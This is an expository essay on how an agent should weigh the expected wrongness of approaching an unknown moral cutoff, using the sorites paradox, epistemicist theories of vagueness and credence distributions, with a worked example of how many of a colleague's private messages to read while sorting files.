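# How far to stay from a forbidden cutoff whose location is unknown: pricing the expected wrongness

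## Limits that are sharp but cannot be located

Many prohibitions apply to conduct that comes in degrees. A father watching his two-year-old in a park may look away for one second but not for five minutes. As Schoenfield observes in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), it is much harder to say whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, collects further cases: how many lies a person can tell and still count as honest, how much pain one can inflict without cruelty, and how much blood one can take from somebody without wronging them. In each case the acts form a series from clearly permissible to clearly impermissible, and any two neighbours are so alike that nobody wants to put the limit between them.

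If there is an exact limit but nobody can find it, anyone with a reason to go some way along the scale has to decide how far short of the limit's likely position to stop. One method treats the limit like any other uncertain quantity. The agent making the choice spreads its degrees of belief over the places where the limit might lie. For each stopping place, it works out the probability of having gone too far and multiplies that by how bad going too far would be. The product is the *expected wrongness* of stopping there, which the agent weighs against what it gains.

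### The messages and the heap

An agent is sorting a colleague's files at the colleague's request. Among the work documents are 5,000 private messages, all about equally personal. Each message the agent reads helps it file things correctly and is worth 1 unit to the job. It can read up to 120 of them. Opening one or two to see what a folder contains wrongs nobody, but reading all 5,000 would invade the colleague's privacy. Somewhere in between, the reading becomes an invasion, yet it is hard to believe that any single message makes the difference.

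That last thought leads straight into an ancient puzzle, the *sorites paradox*, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. The usual attribution is to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, who asked how many grains of wheat make a heap. With messages in place of grains, it runs:

- Reading 1 message is not an invasion of privacy.
- If reading 1 message is not an invasion, then reading 2 is not.
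- If reading 2 messages is not an invasion, then reading 3 is not.
- And so on, up to the step from 4,999 to 5,000.
- Therefore reading 5,000 messages is not an invasion.

Every premise looks true and the logic is simple, but the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for an argument of this kind, and the messages meet all of them. There is a finite series ordered along the dimension that matters (here, the number read), neighbours differ only slightly, and the description fits the first member but not the last. The argument also works in reverse, so the paradox favours neither leniency nor caution. Reading 5,000 messages is an invasion, reading one fewer does not change that, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that reading a single message is an invasion too.

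It also has a practical form. The same entry quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who does not care at all about the difference one chocolate makes to his weight. Likewise, an agent that decides before each message that reading one more won't matter will read every message it can.

Since the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false under classical logic, and it can hardly be the first. So for some number *n*, reading *n* messages is not an invasion and reading *n* + 1 is. The same result follows from a principle about whole numbers: if some numbers of messages amount to an invasion, there is a smallest such number, and the number before it is the last permitted one.

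### Why nobody can know the last permitted message

*Epistemicists* accept this consequence. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, summarizes their position as the view that the lines between red and not red, or bald and not bald, are completely sharp, and that vagueness is a matter of ignorance. Its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. On their view there is a last permitted message. If it is the 97th, reading 97 messages is all right and reading 98 is an invasion, but no amount of reflection or research would reveal this.

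Williamson's explanation of the ignorance starts from how words get their meaning. What "invasion of privacy" applies to depends on how speakers are disposed to use the phrase. Nobody can survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows the rule that leads from them to an exact boundary. He also holds, and restates in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, that a person knows something only if their belief is safe from error, meaning it is not too close to a case in which they would have been wrong.

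Suppose the limit is 97 and the agent correctly says "reading 97 messages is not an invasion of privacy." Speakers could easily have used "invasion of privacy" slightly more broadly without anyone noticing, and the limit would then have been 96. The messages would have been the same and the colleague no worse off, but the agent's sentence would have meant something slightly different and been false. The agent would have said it just as confidently, so its correct verdict was lucky and did not amount to knowledge. But the agent can know that reading 40 messages is permitted, because no small change in usage would lower the limit that far.

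Epistemicists generalize this into a *margin-for-error principle*. Applied to the messages, the principle is that if the agent knows that reading *n* is permitted, then reading *n* + 1 is also permitted. If *n* is the last permitted number, reading *n* + 1 is forbidden, so by the principle the agent does not know that reading *n* is permitted, even though it is.

A cautious agent cannot avoid the problem by stopping at the last message that is *definitely* permitted. "Definitely" has borderline cases too, so the agent cannot locate that limit either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses twilight as an example. Twilight lies between day and night, but its beginning is no easier to discern than night's. According to *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, on Williamson's account whether something is definitely so depends on what holds in "sufficiently similar" cases, and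 that phrase is also vague.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the margin-for-error explanation fails wherever the relevant quantity stays the same across all the nearby cases. A moral limit may be such a quantity. If moral truths do not depend on how anyone talks, a small change in the use of "invasion of privacy" does not move the point at which reading becomes wrong, and Schoenfield concludes that the epistemicist account does not suit moral vagueness. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the account against several recent objections. Other explanations of the same ignorance do not appeal to usage. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes one in which "wrong" refers to a single precise kind of act whose boundaries we do not know, and perhaps cannot know. Sorensen has attributed the ignorance to the fact that nothing in the world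 makes a borderline statement true or false.

Calculating expected wrongness does not depend on which explanation is right, because the method needs only a sharp limit and an agent that cannot tell where it is. The sharpness of the limit is a contested assumption. Even epistemicists grant that it sounds implausible, and most theorists of vagueness reject hidden boundaries and attribute vagueness to the meanings of words.

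### From ignorance to credence

Sorensen (1995), in *Unknowable Obligations*, imagines two indistinguishable buttons. One saves Greensboro and the other destroys it, and doing nothing also destroys it. He answers that you ought to guess correctly, which is true but doesn't help you choose. The agent with the messages is better placed because it can make going too far less likely by reading fewer of them. It also has some idea of where the limit is. It may think a limit near 100 is much more likely than one near 60, and rule out a limit near 5.

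A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent's credences in a complete list of rival possibilities add up to 1. The credence that a particular message is the last permitted one can be tiny but has to stay above zero, because these credences together make up the agent's certainty that the limit is somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness sets out an argument for this from betting. Suppose that the agent will bet at any odds, for every message in the series, that this message is not the limit. If there is a limit, exactly one of those bets loses, and a bookmaker can collect without knowing which one.

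The limit, or *cutoff*, C, is the number of the last permitted message. The number that the agent reads is its *position*, x. The reading is wrong if x is greater than C. The *penalty*, K, is how bad it is to cross the cutoff, measured in the same units as the gain. Here K is 100, so one invasion of privacy weighs as much as 100 messages' worth of useful sorting.

In a simple case, the agent is sure that the cutoff C is 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120, and gives each value a credence of 0.2. The table shows the agent's penalty at several positions for each possible cutoff.

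| If the cutoff is | x = 75 | x = 85 | x = 95 | x = 105 | x = 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the possibilities, each weighted by its credence. At 95 messages the agent has crossed the cutoff in two of the five cases, so the expected wrongness is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The gain is 95 wherever the cutoff is, so the expected net value is 55. The actual net value is 95 if the agent has not crossed the cutoff and −5 if it has, so no possible outcome is worth 55.

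The *cumulative probability* F(x) is the agent's credence that the cutoff C lies below x, in which case reading x messages crosses it. In the example, F(95) is 0.4. When every crossing is equally bad, the expected wrongness at x is K × F(x).

### Why an average of jumps is smooth

In each of the first four rows of the table, the penalty is zero up to the cutoff and the full 100 from the next message on. The average in the bottom row climbs in steps of 20, one for each place where the cutoff might be, because passing a possible cutoff adds only the penalty weighted by the credence that the cutoff is there.

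The steps shrink as the number of possible locations grows. If the agent spreads its credence equally over every whole number from 80 to 120, there are 41 locations, and each step is 100/41, or about 2.4 units. If it measures its reading in tenths of a message, there are 401 locations, and each step is about a quarter of a unit. In the limit, the average becomes a straight ramp that rises by 2.5 units per message, from 0 at 80 messages to 100 at 120 messages. An agent with more credence in the middle of the range than at its ends gets an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle.

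The mathematician Émile Borel used a curve of this shape in 1907 to model the word "heap". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws one for "tall", where a fixed threshold gives a step and a threshold drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 180 cm gives a smooth rise. Borel was modelling variation in how different speakers apply a word. In the case of the messages, the cutoff is fixed, and the curve reflects only the agent's uncertainty about where it is. Expected wrongness can therefore rise smoothly even though the wrong is all or nothing and reading 95 messages cannot be 40 per cent of an invasion of privacy.

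### The standard case

When the possible locations form a continuum, a *density* f describes the credence. The credence that C lies in some interval is the area under f over that interval, and F(x) is the whole area to the left of x. The standard case uses the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10:

f(x) = (1 / (10√(2π))) × exp(−(x − 100)² / 200)

This gives about 95 per cent credence that the cutoff lies between 80 and 120.

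| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | cutoff | the point past which reading is wrong | fixed but unknown |
| x | position | how many messages the agent reads | 0 to 120 |
| f, F | credence distribution | density and cumulative probability for C | normal, mean 100 |
| | spread | standard deviation of the credence distribution | 10 |
| b | gain rate | gain from reading one more message | 1 |
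| K | penalty | disvalue of crossing the cutoff | 100 |
| K × F(x) | expected wrongness | penalty averaged over the possible cutoffs | 100 × F(x) |
| | distance kept | how far short of the centre of its credence the agent stops | 100 − x |

The expected wrongness is 0.13 units at 70 messages, 2.3 at 80, 15.9 at 90, 50 at 100, 84.1 at 110 and 97.7 at 120. The last figure is 2.3 units short of 100 because the agent has a small credence that all 120 messages are permitted.

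The same figures partly explain why the sorites is persuasive. Each message covers an interval of width 1 on the scale. The credence that the cutoff falls in that interval is roughly 1 in 74,000 around 60, 1 in 185 around 80, and still only about 1 in 25 at 100, where the density is highest. An agent that considers the messages one at a time is therefore right to think, of each one, that it is probably not the one that crosses the cutoff.

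## Forming a credence about where the cutoff lies

The standard case assumed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a spread of 10. An agent using the method has to come up with such a curve itself. It first needs a reason to have credences about where a vague limit lies, because several theories of vagueness imply that there is no fact to be uncertain about.

### Borderline cases as ordinary uncertainty

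Williams borrows a case from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. You are fairly sure, but not certain, that you promised at a party to vote for Mary as party president, and you have since learned that Fred has much better policies. In this version, you are unsure what happened. Williams then alters the case so that you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk nor clearly sober enough to make a binding promise. You now know all the underlying facts and still cannot tell whether you promised.

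If the uncertainty in the altered case is ordinary, you don't need a new theory to make decisions about it. Any rule that works for poor memory or unreliable witnesses will also work for borderline promises, since it is hard to see why the source of the uncertainty should matter. Weighting a penalty by a probability is one such rule, so expected wrongness depends on whether vagueness can be reduced to ordinary uncertainty.

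Williams grants that the reduction looks odd at first, because an uncertain person can wonder about the answer, look for evidence and hope, while someone who believes there is no fact about the promise has nothing to wonder about. Epistemicists avoid this difficulty because they think the fact exists. John Hawthorne, whose defence of moral epistemicism appeared in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2022), thinks long deliberation makes little sense once a person knows a case is borderline, because they also know they will not find the answer. They can still fear that the act is wrong and have some credence that it is. On this view, the agent with the messages should stop trying to work out whether the 97th or the 98th is the last permitted one and decide using its credences.

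### Uncertainty about facts or about values

Accepting the reduction does not settle which rule for ordinary uncertainty applies. Suppose a moral rule gives an outcome the value 1 if it has some vague feature D and 0 otherwise. An act will produce a borderline case of D, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the outcome has D. If this is uncertainty about a fact, the act has an expected value of 0.5, and the agent should prefer an alternative worth 0.8.

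Williams holds that uncertainty about what is valuable, or *normative uncertainty*, should be left out of the average. If the agent's uncertainty about D is normative, the act is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent is not in a position to know whether the alternative worth 0.8 is better.

The same choice arises with the messages. If the uncertainty is factual, the expected net value in the standard case is 95 − 31 = 64 for reading 95 messages and 80 − 2 = 78 for reading 80, so reading 80 is better. If the uncertainty is normative, reading 95 is worth either 95 or −5, reading 80 is worth either 80 or −20, and the agent may not rank the two options by averaging these values.

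The agent's uncertainty about the cutoff could be normative or factual. It looks normative because the agent can know everything about an outcome and still not know its value. But the agent also knows word for word the rule that it must not invade the colleague's privacy. It is unsure only whether this much reading counts as an invasion, which suggests the uncertainty is factual. Williams leans towards this second view, though he knows of no compelling argument for it. He is more confident of it when the vagueness comes from the wording of a promise. If the agent had promised not to read "too much", its uncertainty about whether 95 messages would break the promise would be factual.

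Even if the uncertainty is normative, the calculation could answer a question that Williams sets aside, which is what an agent should rationally do if it wants to be moral but is unsure what morality demands.

### Credences that are not single numbers

The calculation also requires a precise credence. Some philosophers treat uncertainty as suspended judgement, which gives the agent no probability to multiply the penalty by. Others allow *imprecise* credences, which they represent by a set of distributions. Suppose the agent accepts as possible any bell curve for the cutoff's location with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean between 90 and 110. The probability that it has crossed the cutoff at 85 messages is then between 0.6 and 31 per cent, so with a penalty of 100, the expected wrongness is between 0.6 and 31 units.

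Theorists disagree about how to make decisions with such ranges. Susanna Rinard interprets an imprecise credence as indeterminacy in what the agent believes. Williams points out that Rinard's decision theory, applied to borderline moral cases, implies only that it is indeterminate what the agent should do.

An argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang challenges precise credences. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity may give to either. If they had precise credences about which was better, the two options would need exactly equal expected values, and adding a penny to one donation would decide the choice. But the extra penny leaves them as torn as before. Chang's argument is about comparing different kinds of value, so it challenges the penalty K more than a credence about the cutoff, because K depends on how much useful sorting one invasion of privacy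 outweighs.

### Moral words that do not shift

Williams's main objection to epistemicism in ethics is that moral words have stable meanings, which is incompatible with Williamson's explanation of ignorance. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a Twin Earth where people use "permissible" to praise, blame and guide action, just as on Earth. But its use there follows Kant's categorical imperative, while on Earth it follows a theory about good consequences. Visitors from Earth would think that the inhabitants disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that the word meant something else there. If the visitors are right, even a large difference in usage doesn't change the meaning.

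An epistemicist can reply that the meaning might still shift slightly. Williams answers that the Twin Earth case is just as convincing when the two communities differ only over borderline cases.

Williams suggests another way to save the reduction, which is to treat moral limits as unsettled features of the world about which people can have ordinary credences. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron take a similar view of the future. They hold that it can be unsettled and that ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude to it. For example, it may be indeterminate today whether flooding will stop the trains tomorrow, but a passenger can still sensibly think it unlikely.

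Hawthorne considers what follows if "permissible" has a stable meaning because it picks out a single natural property. A follower of Williamson would then stop calling the cutoff vague, but people would be just as ignorant of where it lies. They would be like someone who looks at a rod and cannot tell its length to the nearest nanometre. Expected wrongness is easiest to apply in this case, since credences were designed for such plain ignorance.

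Hawthorne also answers an argument from Schoenfield, who imagines a couple agonizing over whether an abortion would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses "permissible", and by morning they have calculated the answer. Schoenfield finds it implausible that such data could settle a moral question, and argues that epistemicists must say they could. Hawthorne replies with Williamson's point that nobody can calculate a word's meaning from its use. Williamson writes in his article *What makes it a heap?* that one of the deepest sources of resistance to the epistemic view is the contrary idea that all truths are accessible from truths in the language of natural science.

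### If there is no fact about the limit

Many philosophers think borderline statements are neither true nor false, both true and false, or true to a degree. Williams shows how this affects decisions with the example of a bower bird that values outcomes by how many blue things they contain. The bird can peck right to create one more blue thing, or peck left to create two borderline blue things.

- If borderline statements are neither true nor false, it is not true that the two new things are blue, and pecking left adds nothing.
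- If they are both true and false, it is true that the new things are blue, and pecking left adds 2.
- If truth comes in degrees and each new thing is blue to degree 0.6, pecking left adds 1.2. At degree 0.4 it adds only 0.8, and the bird should peck right.

These figures assume a rule that counts a thing when it is *true* that the thing is blue. In classical logic, this is the same as counting the blue things. On the rival theories, the two rules can differ, and if the bird counts blue things instead, the value of pecking left may be indeterminate.

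The table applies the same reasoning to reading 95 messages, with a rule that penalizes reading when it is true that the reading is an invasion. The last row assumes that the degree of truth matches the probability in the standard case.

| Borderline statements are | Confidence that reading 95 is an invasion | Penalty at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| true or false, but nobody knows which | 0.31 | 0 or 100, with an average of 31 |
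| neither true nor false | none, and none that it is not | 0 |
| both true and false | full, and full that it is not | 100 |
| true to a degree | 0.31 | 31 for certain |

If borderline statements are neither true nor false, the agent can read any borderline number of messages without penalty. If they are both true and false, the full penalty applies from the first borderline number. On the degree view, the numbers are the same as for expected wrongness, but the agent isn't taking a gamble, because reading 95 messages really would be 31 per cent of an invasion.

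Williams tests these theories on a simple choice. You have promised the bower bird something blue, and you can bring it a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Obviously you should bring the spoon. The most promising versions of the "neither" and "both" theories permit you to bring either object, and they struggle to explain why you should bring the spoon. Degree theorists can say that bringing the spoon is permissible to a higher degree, so Williams rates their account the best of those that give up the classical picture of truth.

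Williams's own proposal, *mind making*, keeps classical logic but treats it as indeterminate which exact limit is correct. The agent has to make up its mind, which commits it to the same limit in later cases. Any act that is not determinately wrong is acceptable, but Williams adds that a moral agent will choose a determinately permissible act when it can, because otherwise it is not acting rightly by a reliable process. The agent with the messages can always do so by stopping at 40. But mind making does not settle how much useful sorting the agent should give up for that safety.

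### The scale, the clear cases and the quartiles

If the limit is sharp and the agent's uncertainty about it is ordinary, the next task is to decide how to distribute the agent's credence over the possible cutoffs. This requires a scale that ranks acts by how close they come to being wrong. Counting messages works here only because they are all about equally personal. *Vagueness: Two Myths* (Watson, 2026) quotes Sagid Salles on the same problem with baldness. Baldness depends on how the hair is arranged as well as how much there is, so a bald person may have more hairs than someone who isn't bald. If a few of the messages were love letters, the agent would do better to give them more weight.

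The choice of scale also affects the shape. An agent that finds a limit of 50 as likely as one of 200 is thinking in ratios and should put its bell curve on the logarithm of the number. With a spread of 10 messages, or about 10 per cent, this makes little difference. The point two standard deviations below the centre is 80 on the plain scale and 82 on the logarithmic one. With a spread of 30, those figures become 40 and 55, and the plain curve puts about 0.04 per cent of the credence on negative numbers of messages, which are impossible.

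Next the agent identifies the clear cases. Reading 2 messages is permissible and reading 5,000 is not, so almost all its credence should go to cutoffs between those numbers. The agent can narrow this range by considering 20 and 500, then 40 and 200, until it is no longer confident which side of the cutoff a number falls on.

For the middle of the range, the agent can look for *quantiles*, the positions below which a given share of its credence lies. The median is the point that the agent thinks the cutoff is equally likely to fall above or below. The lower quartile is the x at which the agent has no preference between two bets with the same prize, one that wins if the cutoff is below x and one that wins if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row. Nobody could actually settle the first bet, but Hawthorne allows that a being with far greater cognitive powers could know where borderline limits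 lie, so the agent can imagine such a being settling it.

Suppose the credence about the cutoff has a median of 100 and quartiles of 93.3 and 106.7. On a bell curve, the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the mean, so the standard deviation is 6.7/0.674, or about 10, as in the standard case.

### Evidence from how people use the word

The agent can also ask how people apply a phrase such as "invasion of privacy". Borel's essay on the heap suggests one way to organize the answers. Barberousse and Egré (2014), in *Borel on the Heap*, call the essay probably the first statistical account of vagueness. Borel's curve comes from the Gaussian law of measurement errors, which describes how repeated measurements scatter around a value. If 400 people each name the number of messages at which reading becomes an invasion, their answers might form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard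 deviation of 10. About 16 per cent of them would then call reading 90 messages an invasion.

This 16 per cent need not equal the agent's credence that 90 messages is past the cutoff. If the cutoff were the median answer in the population, a survey of 400 people would locate it with a standard error of about 0.6 messages, and the agent's credence should be spread over a much narrower range than the speakers' answers. If the cutoff depends on usage in a way nobody can calculate, as epistemicists think, the range should be wider than in the median case, but the survey can't determine how much wider. If moral limits do not depend on usage, the answers are opinions about the limit, and everyone may be wrong in the same direction. According to Barberousse and Egré, Borel himself used statistical fluctuation to undermine the idea that vague words have sharp boundaries, so he would not have used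 the data to locate a hidden boundary.

Lassiter and Goodman's *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation* (2017) offers a different kind of evidence. It starts from a common account of words like "expensive", which *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter, explains as "more expensive than some threshold", where the context determines the threshold. Lassiter and Goodman treat the threshold as an unknown that a listener infers. On hearing "tall", the listener updates on the person's height s and the threshold θ together. Linglib, a software library that documents the model, gives the formula as:

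P(s, θ | "tall") ∝ P("tall" | s, θ) × P(s) × P(θ)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a speaker would choose the word, given the height and the threshold. The other two are the listener's prior beliefs about heights and thresholds.

A simple version has a speaker who either says "tall" or says nothing. Let q be the share of people taller than the threshold. Learning that someone is above it multiplies the probability of their actual height by 1/q, so a high threshold makes the word more informative. But a high threshold also means that the word is true of fewer people. Let α measure how strongly the speaker favours the more useful option and c the effort of speaking. If the listener starts with no view about the threshold, its probability afterwards is proportional to:

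q / (1 + e^(αc) × q^α)

With α = 4 and c = 2, this is highest at q ≈ 0.10, which puts the most likely threshold about 1.27 standard deviations above the average height. A threshold at the average is about 29 times less likely than that, and a threshold three standard deviations above the average is about 57 times less likely. The listener therefore has a hump-shaped credence over thresholds, which is the kind of distribution the agent with the messages needs.

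Suppose the colleague had said "don't read a lot of my private messages", and that people who sort files for others read 60 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The most likely threshold for "a lot" is then 60 + 1.27 × 30, or about 98. But if snooping became more common and the average rose to 120, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 158. That may be right for the meaning of "a lot", but it is harder to accept as a limit on invading someone's privacy, which doesn't become permissible because many people do it. The model can help the agent interpret an instruction, but it gives weaker evidence about a moral limit that applies whatever people usually do.

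### Why the credence is hard to check

Forecasters who give a 70 per cent chance of rain can check how often it rains on those days and correct themselves if the answer is 40 per cent. The agent can't do this because nothing happens when it opens the first forbidden message, and nobody can tell it afterwards which one that was. The colleague may be upset about 60 messages or relaxed about 110, but neither reaction reveals the cutoff. An agent whose spread is 10 when it ought to be 30 can therefore sort files for years without discovering the error.

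The agent can still check its credence indirectly. It can ask itself the same question in terms of messages read and then in terms of messages left unread, and see whether the answers agree. It can also predict other people's verdicts before asking for them, or compare its curve with one that somebody else formed independently. These checks can expose inconsistency and eccentric judgement, but an agent that passes them all could still be overconfident, and so could everyone it consulted.

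### Doubt about the spread

Since it can't test its spread, the agent should be unsure of that too. Suppose it thinks a spread of 5 and a spread of 30 equally likely, with a mean of 100 in both cases. Its overall credence is then an even mixture of two bell curves:

F(x) = ½ Φ((x − 100)/5) + ½ Φ((x − 100)/30)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability for a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of the mixture is the average of 25 and 900, or 462.5, so its standard deviation is about 21.5. The table compares the mixture with a single bell curve of the same standard deviation and with the standard case.

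| Credence that the cutoff is below | Mixture of spreads 5 and 30 | Bell curve, spread 21.5 | Standard case, spread 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 19.6% | 32.1% | 15.9% |
| 80 | 12.6% | 17.6% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 40 | 1.1% | 0.3% | about 1 in a billion |
| 20 | 0.19% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

Near the centre, the mixture gives less credence to an early cutoff than the single curve with the same overall spread. Further out it gives more, by a factor of about 4 at 40 messages and 19 at 20 messages. Such a distribution is said to have *fat tails*. The mixture's 1.1 per cent credence in a cutoff below 40 is half of the 2.3 per cent that the curve with spread 30 has there. The curve with spread 5 adds practically nothing, because 40 is twelve standard deviations below its mean.

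Even a small doubt about the spread has a large effect. An agent that is 90 per cent confident the spread is 10, and gives the other 10 per cent to a spread of 30, has a credence of 0.23 per cent that the cutoff is below 40. That is more than two million times the credence it would have if it were certain the spread was 10.

The mixture of 5 and 30 has the same quartiles as the standard case, 93.3 and 106.7, so an agent that elicits only its median and quartiles cannot tell which of the two credences it has. The 5th percentile differs, at 84 in the standard case and 62 in the mixture. The agent should ask itself about such points directly, since the lower tail can have a large effect on where it should stop.

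### Vague ends and scattered limits

Since "clear case" is as vague as "definitely permitted", the agent cannot locate the ends of its range exactly either. It can divide its credence among several possible ranges instead of spreading it all evenly from 80 to 120. If it gives equal credence to the ranges 70 to 130, 80 to 120 and 90 to 110, with an even spread inside each, its credence that 75 messages is past the cutoff rises from 0 to 2.8 per cent. In practice, credence should shrink gradually towards the ends and reach zero only where the agent is certain the cutoff does not lie.

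There may be no single cutoff at all. Watson agrees with epistemicists that every borderline statement is true or false, but denies that a sharp line separates the true ones from the false ones. He compares a vague word to a wall that shades from black to white. The middle looks grey from a distance, but it consists entirely of black dots and white dots, and no point on the wall has only black to its left and only white to its right. Watson thinks that true and false uses of a vague word are mixed in this way. For example, some speeds below 80.492 mph might be fast, and some speeds above it might not be.

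His reason is that meaning depends on use, and people use vague words erratically in borderline cases. He imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers that reviews every possible use of a word. A statement is false if the jury agrees that it is false, and true otherwise. In borderline cases the jury's verdicts would be haphazard, so which statements are true would be haphazard too. A traditional epistemicist can accept that use is erratic without accepting that truth is. The rule that determines meaning from use could smooth out the noise, just as taking the median of 400 erratic answers gives a single number.

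If Watson is right, the probability that the cutoff lies below x no longer means anything. The agent instead needs a probability p(x) that stopping at x is wrong, which corresponds to the share of white dots around that point on the wall. Expected wrongness becomes K × p(x). If p(x) equals F(x) everywhere, each stopping place has the same expected wrongness as before, but there is no longer a single limit from which to measure how far the agent has gone. A driver who accelerates into the borderline region is also certain to pass through some forbidden speeds, whereas with a single cutoff a driver who stops early enough never exceeds the limit.

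This model fits the messages example poorly. An agent that has read 96 messages has also read 95, and if reading the 95 invaded the colleague's privacy, reading one more does not undo that. The same holds for any wrong that accumulates, such as lies told or blood taken, so a single cutoff models these wrongs better. Watson's proposal is more plausible for speeds or degrees of loudness, where a higher value replaces a lower one rather than including it.

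## Setting the penalty for crossing

Expected wrongness depends on both the probability of crossing and the penalty K. The standard case sets K at 100 whether the agent reads one message too many or twenty. An agent using the method has to decide how large the penalty is and how it depends on the distance past the cutoff.

### Fixed, growing and mixed penalties

The *overshoot* is the number of messages read past the cutoff, x − C. A *fixed* penalty is K for any overshoot. A *growing* penalty is k for each message of overshoot, or k(x − C) in total. A *mixed* penalty is the sum of the two, K + k(x − C).

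With a growing penalty, the expected wrongness is k times the expected overshoot. This is the average of x − C over all the possible cutoffs, counting it as zero wherever the agent has not crossed, and it equals the area under the curve F to the left of x. For the standard bell curve, the expected overshoot is:

10 × (φ(z) + z × Φ(z)), where z = (x − 100)/10

Φ is the same cumulative probability as before, and φ is its density. The table compares three penalties that each equal 100 at an overshoot of 20 messages.

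| | Fixed: 100 | Growing: 5 per message | Mixed: 50, plus 2.5 per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an overshoot of 1 | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Penalty for an overshoot of 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty for an overshoot of 40 | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Expected wrongness at 80 messages | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Expected wrongness at 90 messages | 15.9 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Expected wrongness at 100 messages | 50.0 | 19.9 | 35.0 |
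| Expected wrongness at 110 messages | 84.1 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

At 90 messages, the growing penalty produces about a quarter of the expected wrongness of the fixed one. If reading 90 crosses the cutoff, the average overshoot is only about 5 messages, so the agent can read further before it stops.

### Whether one message can matter so much

The intuition behind the sorites seems to support the growing penalty. If the cutoff is 97, reading 98 messages hardly seems worse than reading 97, yet a fixed penalty makes it worse by 100 messages' worth of useful sorting.

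But this impression is weak evidence against a jump, because an agent that fully believed in the jump would share it. Each message is unlikely to be the one that crosses, so none adds more than about 4 units to the expected wrongness, even though the one that crosses adds 100 units of actual wrongness.

Crossing the cutoff may also be a different kind of act from coming close to it, which is a positive reason for the penalty to jump there. Tenenbaum (2017) argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that seriously endangering somebody and exposing them to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, even though gradually raising the risk turns one into the other. Likewise, invading the colleague's privacy gives them a grievance and calls for an apology, while permitted reading does neither, even when it comes very close to the limit.

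A purely fixed penalty gives an agent that is sure it has already crossed the cutoff no reason to stop. Reading all 5,000 messages would incur the same penalty of 100 as reading 98, but would bring a gain of 5,000. The problem doesn't appear in the example because the agent can't read more than 120 messages. Wherever an agent can go far past the cutoff, the penalty has to grow with the distance.

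The best shape for the penalty depends on the kind of limit. A fixed penalty suits a rope that snaps at some unknown load, because one kilogram too many drops the load just as fifty would. A growing penalty is better for a drug whose side effects begin at an unknown dose and worsen slowly. For privacy, a mixed penalty is probably best, because it matters both whether the reading is an invasion and how large the invasion is. With at most 120 messages to read, a fixed penalty is a tolerable simplification, and it keeps the formula at K × F(x).

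### Whether crossing forfeits the gain

So far the agent has kept the benefit of its sorting even when it has invaded the colleague's privacy. The alternative is that crossing also cancels the gain. With a gain rate of b, the two versions of the expected net value are:

- gain kept: bx − K × F(x)
- gain forfeited: bx − (K + bx) × F(x)

Forfeiture acts as an extra penalty that grows with how much the agent has already done. In the standard case, it lowers the expected net value of reading only from 78 to 76 for 80 messages, but from 64 to 35 for 95. Even with K at zero, forfeiture gives the agent a reason to hold back, because reading 80 messages is then worth 78 on average and reading 100 is worth only 50.

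A milder rule cancels only the gain from messages past the cutoff. This is the same as a growing penalty with k equal to b, and at 95 messages the agent loses just 2 units on average.

Sometimes forfeiture is a fact about the outcome, as when the colleague would throw the sorted files away on learning how the agent had sorted them. Otherwise, whoever sets the agent's goals has to decide whether a benefit obtained by wrongdoing should count. If it counts, a gain larger than K can justify even a certain crossing. If crossing forfeits the gain, a certain crossing is worth −K, however large the gain would have been. But well-sorted files are useful however they were sorted, and an agent that treats them as worthless is working with a false description of the result. Forfeiting the gain also counts the lost work twice if K already includes it.

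### Inferring the penalty from choices

Few people could say how many messages an agent would have to sort to outweigh one invasion of privacy. It is easier to ask the agent's *principal*, the person it acts for, about particular gambles. Here the principal is the colleague, who would also be the one wronged.

Suppose an option brings a gain of g and crosses the cutoff with probability p. If the agent keeps the gain even when it crosses, the option is worth taking when g is at least the expected penalty, p × K. A principal who accepts the option is therefore setting K at no more than g/p, and one who refuses it is setting K at no less than g/p.

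- The principal accepts a gain of 10 at a 1 per cent chance of crossing, so K is at most 10/0.01 = 1,000.
- The principal refuses a gain of 5 at the same chance, so K is at least 5/0.01 = 500.

Also asking about a gain of 7 would move one end of the range to 700. If crossing forfeits the gain, the condition becomes g(1 − p) ≥ p × K, and the original two answers imply that K is between 495 and 990.

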